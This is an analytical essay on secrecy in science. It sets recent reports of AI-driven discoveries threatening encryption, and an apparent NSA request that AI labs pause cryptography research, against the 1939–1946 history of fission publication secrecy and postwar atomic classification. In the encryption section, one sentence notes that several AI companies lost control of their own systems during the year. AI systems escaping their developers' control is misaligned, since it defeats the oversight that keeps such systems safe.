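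The second discovery is much harder to assess. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not discuss whether it involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who made it and why it was secret to the NSA. Officials have therefore confirmed that someone is withholding the details, but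 they have not said who made that decision.

The NSA publicly urged the owners of the most sensitive government and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, and told them to remove several methods it does not approve for such systems. Some of these methods are widely used to secure websites and sign software. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not say anyone has broken them, so the list does not reveal the discovery. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others backed the call in a joint statement. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed on "something" and could not yet give all the details.

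The NSA may also have asked for something closer to wartime secrecy. *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to suspend their cryptography research. Any further work would reportedly take place in a small separate team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Financial Times reported the same request and said it did not concern the lattice papers. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied these reports. If the reports are true, the NSA made a request rather than issuing an order, much as some physicists in 1939 asked their colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission.

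### Whether secrecy helps to protect encryption

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for the flu papers, because a defence already exists and needs time to spread. A browser or a large website can change its encryption through a software update, much as it would to fix an ordinary flaw. Whitehouse said that 70% of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Other systems need new hardware. The British timetable allows until 2031 for the highest-priority services and until 2035 for the rest, and an American executive order from June sets similar dates. Cornelißen reports that Cloudflare has brought its own target forward to 2027.

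No update can protect data that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. If the undisclosed discovery makes any of that old data readable, publishing the method would expose it at once. Keeping the method secret would at least delay this, unless someone steals it from the company that found it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the risk of such a theft, which is serious after a year in which several AI companies lost control of their own systems.

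The main argument against secrecy is that people trust encryption because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try. If the companies stop looking, a weakness may remain until an attacker finds it. A small group reporting to the NSA could continue some of the search, but outside cryptographers could not check its results or start developing replacements for the weakened encryption. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, which gives it some reason to keep a useful weakness secret. There is no evidence that it has done so here, and it warned the public within weeks.

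Partial secrecy also causes confusion. News of Anthropic's results spread after a workshop in mid-November, and by the last weekend of the month people were speculating that AI had broken modern encryption. According to The Block, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. The result behind that rumour was harmless, but organisations now have to decide how much to spend on a discovery whose details they cannot see, and some may conclude from the earlier false alarm that they can wait.

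How long the secret lasts depends on how soon someone else rediscovers it, and there is very little evidence about that. The inventors of RSA found their method four years after Cocks, but none of them had AI models to help. If an AI model made this discovery, a rival model of similar ability might make it too, particularly now that two governments have announced that it exists. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind developers in China. Rediscovery could take longer if the first model needed unusual guidance from expert mathematicians, because a rival would need such experts too.

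### What AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies already withhold much of their research, mostly without any government asking. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long one of the most open laboratories, had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

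Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company left out a detail for commercial or safety reasons. A company that withholds a training method for commercial reasons also keeps it from people who might misuse it, at least for a while. But commercial interest is a poor guide to what should be withheld for safety. It gives a company good reason to hide a cheaper way of training, but little reason to hide a finding that helps criminals and not competitors.

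Rivals often catch up even when a developer withholds its methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI explained little about the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said performed about as well as o1, and published the model's weights and a paper on its training. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means training on their outputs. DeepSeek could also have learned a lot just from seeing that o1 worked, and the episode does not show how much each contributed.

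The best open-weight models trail the best hosted models by roughly four to seven months, which suggests that methods spread at a similar speed, although the lag measures what models can do rather than how soon a rival learns any one method. A lead of that length can be worth billions to a company. If a finding threatened encryption, the same lead would cover only a small part of the time needed to replace the vulnerable systems, which governments expect to take into the 2030s.

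## The physicists who stopped publishing, 1939 to 1945

In 1939, some physicists asked their colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. No government backed the request, and most of those who wanted secrecy were refugees from Hitler's Europe with no authority over anyone. They had to persuade laboratories in several countries to give up the chance to publish first, which scientists value highly.

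### Szilard's proposal

The idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933. He wondered whether a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could make a nucleus release two more neutrons. Those two could set off two more nuclei, then four, then eight, and the chain reaction would release an enormous amount of energy. He did not know which material would do this, but he patented the idea in 1934 and got the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard was probably trying to interest the authorities in paying for research, but that they were not interested.

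In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share their results on nuclear chain reactions only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). The versions he had in mind at the time would not have worked.

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Szilard, who had moved there, saw that this could be the reaction he was looking for if each split released enough new neutrons. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while he thought it meant assuming the reaction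 would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of nuclear physicists in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. He did not ask Joliot to do anything yet, but said he might cable later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and mentioned his work on fission but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

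### Why Joliot refused

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. When he learned of the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, the average number of neutrons each split releases.

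The number of neutrons released by each split matters because many of them escape from the uranium or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. A chain reaction continues only if at least one neutron from each split splits another nucleus. The Columbia group estimated that each split released about two neutrons, which would let the reaction continue even if half of them were lost. The true figure is about 2.5, which allows a loss of 60%. The French later estimated about 3.5, which would allow a loss of 71% and made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it was.

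On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the dates would show who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but agreed to the plan. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined.

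Joliot answered in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work by Richard Roberts in Washington. Szilard explained that Roberts had seen only a few late neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction, and that his group had agreed to withhold future papers. Joliot cabled back, "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* from 1945, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined the pact. That letter was probably by Roberts, so the two accounts roughly agree.

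The French had other reasons, which Weart pieced together from letters and interviews. Joliot believed in open science. His group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and thought it would struggle to get money for power research if others published first. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing. Even if everyone kept to the pact, manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany.

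On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per split, and the Columbia group stopped holding back its papers. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard by the research institute MIRI, concludes that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart is more cautious about the Soviet Union, where he thinks the publication may have played a role.

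The pact would probably have gained months at most. Physicists everywhere could already read in the French note from March that fission releases neutrons, and a German group could have counted them. The experiment needed a strong radioactive source and some ingenuity, though, so few laboratories could have done it quickly.

### Graphite, plutonium and another try at secrecy

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and American physicists kept publishing almost as before. By October, journals around the world had printed nearly a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*.

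In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked the government's small uranium committee to deal with secrecy. At the committee's meeting in late April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

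Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made a reactor using graphite, a form of carbon, look possible. Neutrons from fission travel fast, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains the reaction. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Heavy water works well but was extremely scarce. Graphite was much easier to get, but until their measurement nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons.

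Szilard suggested that they keep the number secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, had let the group publish in 1939, but this time he had second thoughts and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper that proved more important. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Turner reasoned that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in steps, into a new element that should split easily. This element, later called plutonium, offered an easier route to a bomb because chemists could separate it from uranium, whereas uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest of the uranium. Turner had not seen this implication, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

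On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of the process Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission, so they had not thought to keep it quiet. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Weart writes that the protests helped settle the argument over secrecy.

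Szilard's success with Turner did not keep the idea from Germany. In July 1940 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the German army that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new element that could serve as an explosive.

### How Breit's committee worked

Private requests could not cover every author and journal. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard and with Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee. He proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, and Weart to around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart to review papers in every field of military interest. Breit chaired its six-member subcommittee on uranium. In *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975),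 Breit recalled that he described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

The subcommittee did most of its work by post:

1. An author sent a paper to a journal as usual.
2. If the editor doubted that it was safe to print, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart.
3. Breit usually posted it to all the members of his subcommittee, who gave their opinions.
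4. Breit told the editor whether to publish.
5. The journal printed harmless papers. Breit sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of scientists who were working on the subject.

The committee could not punish anyone, so Breit had to make delay acceptable to authors. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, because they had not yet established their reputations and were giving up more.

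Within a few weeks Breit had stopped American journals from publishing anything significant on fission. Within a year, 237 journals in many fields were cooperating with Eisenhart's committee, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Neither Smyth nor Weart says how many papers the committee held back. One withheld paper reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley sent it to the *Physical Review* in January 1941, and the journal printed it in 1946, along with Turner's paper.

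Smyth calls the arrangement very successful but adds that the committee soon had hardly any papers to review, because most physicists had left for war work. The lack of published papers therefore makes the committee look more effective than it was.

In Britain, secrecy prevented the publication of four short fission papers, so Blackett sent them to the Royal Society, the national academy of science, in November 1940. He admitted he had forgotten about them for some months, according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007).

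### Whether silence steered Germany away from graphite

The best-known claim that this secrecy worked concerns Fermi's carbon measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how far neutrons travelled through Siemens graphite, and concluded that carbon absorbed too many of them. German physicists concentrated on heavy water from then on and never got enough of it. Weart argues that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his measurement, because the Germans could have discovered Bothe's mistake.

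*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this on the basis of German wartime reports. Physicists express absorption as the size of the target that each atom presents to a neutron, here in millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned some of it and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7. He attributed the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to the carbon itself. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so carbon was at best borderline.

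Bothe had missed the boron in the Siemens graphite. It made up only seven atoms in a million, but a boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so the boron absorbed more than all the carbon around it. Some of the boron escaped as the graphite burned, so measuring the ash could not reveal it. Fermi burned American graphite in the same month and was also puzzled to find too little absorption in the ash. Bothe's figures were also too high because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. With modern values, Park and colleagues put the absorption of pure carbon at about 3.2 millibarns and that of the Siemens graphite at 7.7.

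Fermi's secret number was 3.0, which is nearly right, but Park and colleagues think he got so close because of errors in his experiment. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had also predicted 3.0 in the winter of 1939–40. If Fermi's number had been published, the Germans would therefore have learned that an experiment supported a figure they already had.

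German physicists also found the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it in April 1941, a few months after Bothe's experiment, but Bothe apparently never learned of the report directly. Army Ordnance, which ran the project, gave reports only to people it thought needed them. German secrecy may therefore have done more than American secrecy to preserve Bothe's error.

When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that the graphite sample had contained boron. It still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Siemens had made its best graphite from imported American petroleum coke, a carbon-rich residue of oil refining, but the imports had stopped in January 1940. Other coke was so scarce that German steelmakers could not get enough. American physicists also had trouble with boron until they found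 a Pennsylvania company that used unusually pure coke. They then used the government's highest wartime priority to order about 250 tons of graphite, and Fermi's reactor started in December 1942.

This is strong evidence that the missing number did not decide the matter, though publishing it might still have made a difference. If the Germans had seen Fermi's result in the summer of 1940, they might have suspected impurities before Bothe's experiment and started looking for purer carbon a year earlier. But they would still have needed hundreds of tons of it. MIRI similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was so far behind for other reasons.

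The secrecy may also have misled Allied scientists. Weart notes that two of the French physicists who had fled to England favoured heavy water, and that the British followed their lead and considered carbon unpromising. Seeing Fermi's number could have changed their minds too.

### What the missing papers told Georgy Flerov

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Two years later Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

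He was right, although Americans had hardly hidden the censorship. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. The committee could not easily have disguised the shortage of papers, because Breit already let harmless ones through and physicists had stopped doing the research that would have produced more.

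Flerov's letter shows how secrecy can give away a project's existence, but it probably did not start the Soviet project by itself. Soviet intelligence had reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to the abstract of *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg). Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after prodding from scientists and spies, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. Papers that physicists had published before the silence also helped. In February 1941, Maslov had urged military use of atomic energy on the basis of recent research, most of it published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

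### Why secrecy held in 1940 and not in 1939

The refugee physicists had feared Hitler all along, but many of their American colleagues did not take the danger seriously until 1940, when German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier, but now felt "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The scientists who had to cooperate feared the same enemy, so few of them wanted to help it by publishing.

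Secrecy was also easier to arrange because few people had to agree to it. In March 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the crucial neutron experiments, so an agreement was possible, but a single refusal could wreck it. By 1940 Breit needed only American cooperation, because scientists in the countries at war had already stopped publishing. Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office at the *Physical Review*, so Breit could catch most of them without knowing who was working on what.

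Secrecy could protect only what physicists had not yet published, and by the spring of 1940 the unpublished work was a mixed collection. The table is based mainly on Weart's list of discoveries.

| Finding | When | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Published within weeks |
| Each split releases several neutrons | March–April 1939 | Published, after the pact failed |
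| Uranium-235 is the form that splits easily | 1939 | Published |
| A reactor can work with a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | Withheld, but physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked it out |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Withheld |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | Withheld, but a German physicist had the same idea by July |
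| A bomb needs little enough uranium-235 to be practical | Spring 1940 | Withheld in Britain |

Anyone who had followed the journals until 1940 knew that a chain reaction might be possible. The withheld findings were mostly about how to achieve one and turn it into a weapon, and physicists elsewhere were already working out some of them. Secrecy helped most where rediscovery was slow or where a rival needed something besides the idea, such as tons of pure graphite.

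The physicists also did not expect to stay silent for long. Smyth hoped in 1945 that journals could publish at least part of the withheld work, so that its authors would get credit. By then, control had passed from individual scientists to the journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. Wellerstein told Grace that even military planners had expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war, but in 1946 Congress wrote secrecy into law.

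## Atomic secrecy after the war and the scientists who opposed it

Szilard had done more than anyone to persuade physicists to keep quiet about fission, but by the summer of 1945 he was arguing that secrecy could not protect the United States for long. Germany's surrender in May had removed scientists' main reason for accepting secrecy. Over the next ten years, many physicists feared both the bomb and what secrecy would do to science and democracy, while others feared only one or the other.

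### The Franck Report

Szilard worked in Chicago at a laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. On 11 June 1945 he and six colleagues, led by the German-born physicist James Franck, finished a report to the government on what would follow the war. People remember *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) mainly for its advice not to bomb a Japanese city without warning, but the scientists also asked how long the United States could keep the bomb to itself.

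The committee expected secrecy to protect the American lead for only a few years. British scientists knew as much as American ones apart from some engineering, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. In peacetime the project's own scientists would scatter to universities, and many would keep working on related problems. The committee thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. It also doubted that the United States could corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and so probably had large deposits.

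The committee therefore wanted international control. Inspectors might ration uranium ore, or let countries mine freely but account for every pound. But if the government thought an agreement unlikely, the committee advised keeping the bomb secret and putting off even a demonstration, so that rivals would have to start an arms race without knowing that a bomb worked. It warned that news of a large secret project might still leak and make other countries more suspicious.

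The government did not follow the advice about Japan. A scientific panel that included Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Censors also marked up every copy of the report in ink. Franck and colleagues had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and a censor changed "million" to "thousand".

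In July 1945 Szilard asked Edward Teller, his ally in 1939, to support a petition against using the bomb, and Teller declined. In his reply, quoted in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Teller wrote that using the bomb in combat might even be for the best, if it convinced people that the next war would be fatal. The only cause he felt entitled to take up was "the necessity of lifting the secrecy" on the broad issues. He went on to promote the hydrogen bomb and kept criticising secrecy throughout his career as a weapons scientist.

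### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published Smyth's history of the project. It named the secret sites and explained the basic physics and the ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Officials had argued about whether to publish it until just before Hiroshima. British representatives, whose consent the Americans needed under a wartime agreement, strongly resisted publication, and President Truman made the decision only after both bombings.

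Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, had set three tests for what could go in. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, lists them, and a piece of information had to pass all three:

1. It helped readers understand the project as a whole, or was likely to help American scientists in their work.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew plus the fact that the project had succeeded.
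3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of 15, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last test gave a rough measure of each secret's value, since hiding something a small team could find out in a year would not delay a government for long. Smyth left out how to construct the bomb altogether.

In his preface to the report, Smyth (1945) wrote that citizens could decide national policy wisely "only if they are informed", and he hoped that scientists and engineers would explain the bomb to everyone else. But Groves wrote in the foreword that the book contained everything the public could have for now, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

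Groves's warning fitted the project's plan for publicity. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that officials expected a selective release to make the remaining secrets easier to keep. Scientists and journalists would have an approved account to quote, and anything beyond it would stand out. Wellerstein argues in his book *Restricted Data* that "disclosure could be a form of control as well", as quoted in a review by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

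A Russian translation soon appeared, and according to the same review, the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a copy of the report on his way to the Gulag. The report showed Soviet engineers which of several expensive methods had worked, but it may have added little because Soviet spies had already supplied much more detailed information.

### The campaign against military control

In October 1945 Congress took up a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and allowed military officers to run it. The bill would have given the commission wide powers over research and set heavy penalties for scientists who breached security. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to lobby against it. They argued that good researchers would leave a field run by the army, and that other countries would take military control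 as a sign that the United States was preparing for war. The groups they formed became the Federation of American Scientists.

Their campaign helped stop the bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced another, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The new law created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could appeal to the president.

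The scientists had much less success on secrecy. In February 1946, while Congress was still considering McMahon's bill, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic information. Members of Congress who wanted a tougher law replaced the bill's section called "Dissemination of Information" with one called "Control of Information".

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as all data on producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and on using it to generate power. The only exception was information that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming national defence.

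Normally a government document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret until the AEC released it. The definition didn't mention who had produced the data or paid for the work. Read literally, it covered a calculation that a professor did at home from published papers. People later called such information "born secret". In 1979, the government first went to court to stop a magazine article under this part of the law.

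The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depended on intent. Someone who meant to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who meant to benefit a foreign nation could get up to 20 years in prison, and someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would do either could get up to ten. AEC contractors could not give anyone access to the data until the FBI had investigated that person. Inventors could not patent a discovery useful only for weapons and had to report it to the AEC.

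The same section also told the AEC to encourage the free exchange of ideas "essential to scientific progress". But it banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This ban cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain went on to build its own.

### The scientists who ran the system

Many scientists who disliked secrecy nevertheless helped administer it. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a policy on what to release, and Tolman formed a committee of leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. The committee told Groves it did not believe hiding scientific information could strengthen the country in the long term. It thought there were probably good reasons to keep much of the information secret if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned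 that doing so would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

The committee sorted the project's knowledge into three classes. The examples come from Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who reviewed papers on weapons and described the system in *Physics Today* in November 1950.

| Class | What it covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I: release at once | Basic science with little direct bearing on bombs | Fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, medical research |
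| II: release when the international situation allows | Knowledge useful to science that also bears directly on production or weapons | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes, operation of production plants |
| III: keep until the threat of atomic war recedes | Mainly military information | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures |

Class I rested on the idea that nobody can own a fact of nature, because anyone with the right equipment can measure it. Manley and the three other senior reviewers wrote to Groves in August 1946 that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". They added that trying to keep them classified even for a year or two was bad for the country.

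Even so, the reviewers spent years arguing over particular facts. Manley gives the example of a nuclear constant that scientists had known to within 10% before the war and that the project had measured to within 2%. The better number might help a reactor designer, so a reviewer could reasonably want to withhold it. Releasing it would show everyone which value the American programme trusted. The reviewers also debated whether a book that collected harmless facts could be more dangerous than the same facts scattered through journals. Manley thought a serious rival would be willing to collect them itself.

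By the end of 1946 about 500 documents had been released, many of which outside scientists considered insignificant. In 1947 the AEC declassified more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 documents it reviewed. From September 1948 laboratories could publish in certain fields without asking Washington, and in 1949 they handled 60% of the 1,250 released papers themselves. Manley welcomed these changes as a retreat from the "postwar fear psychosis" in which anything connected with the atom was treated as a secret.

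The AEC told its critics that it had to weigh two kinds of harm. By 1950 it aimed to keep weapons information secret and basic science open unless it related directly to weapons. For cases in between, it asked whether publication would help the American programme more than an enemy's. This was more permissive than the wording of the 1946 Act. Quist notes that officials found it hard to certify that releasing a fact would do no harm, because almost any fact might help a rival a little.

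An industry committee also challenged the claim that secrecy was holding back American companies. It searched secret patent files and the technology for separating uranium with magnets, and found no "huge amount" of useful information still hidden, according to Physics Today's *AEC Group Reports* (1951). But the United States had largely stopped enriching uranium with magnets by then, so that technology was a poor place to look for current secrets.

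*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which a State Department committee released in March 1946, considered the technical information that American negotiators would need to disclose to discuss a treaty. It assumed that a well-equipped country could build a bomb in five years without this information, and estimated that having it might save the country as much as a year. Officials and scientists who opposed secrecy, such as the Franck committee, roughly agreed on how long it could delay a rival, and disagreed mostly about whether the delay justified the secrecy.

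### Norbert Wiener's refusal

While most critics of secrecy wanted the government to release more information, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to give less to the government and its suppliers. During the war he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles, he refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947.

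Wiener (1947) wrote that scholars had traditionally shared their results with anyone who seriously wanted them, but that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He did not want to publish work that militarists could misuse. Szilard had asked physicists in 1939 to withhold results from a hostile government, whereas Wiener was withholding his help from his own government.

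Wiener's refusal could not keep this paper from the armed forces, because the paper belonged to a government organisation and he told the other scientist to ask there. *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, since the army could find another mathematician, and said that Wiener recognised this himself.

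A year later Wiener was more pessimistic about withholding knowledge. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, he concluded that scientists could not suppress the new technology of automatic control, and that if the scrupulous ones tried, they would leave its development to the least responsible engineers. He thought scientists should explain the technology to the public and choose research as far from war as possible. This advice let scientists choose their own work but gave them no way to stop others from building a weapon.

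### The hydrogen bomb article

Some of the critics' strongest evidence came from records the AEC withheld from the public. In 1947 and 1948, AEC officials told their staff not to declassify documents about experiments in which the Manhattan Project had exposed people to radiation. Their reasons included public relations, possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment", according to Quist. None of these reasons involved keeping information from an enemy, so the AEC was using a power meant for national security to protect itself.

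Secrecy also shut the public out of the decision on whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. American officials debated the question after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes this debate inside the government. Supporters warned that Soviet scientists would succeed sooner or later, whatever the United States did. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work would go ahead.

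*Scientific American* then began a four-part series on the new bomb. In the first part, the physicist Louis Ridenour condemned the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy". The second was by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war and wanted the president to reconsider. Bethe had sent his draft to colleagues, so the AEC had seen it. The presses had started by the time the AEC telegraphed the magazine to forbid publication, according to an excerpt from the magazine's history on Bunk, an American history website.

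The magazine stopped the presses and agreed to remove several technical passages. Workers melted down the type that contained them and burned the proofs and 3,000 printed copies, as Portside's *How an Article about the H-Bomb Landed Scientific American in the Middle* (2020) recounts. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes a raid that destroyed every copy of the issue, but 1950 reports mention only the 3,000 printed early in the run. The edited article came out as planned.

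Gerard Piel, the magazine's editor, said the deleted passages included information that others had already published. Around the same time, according to Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), the AEC told its scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb.

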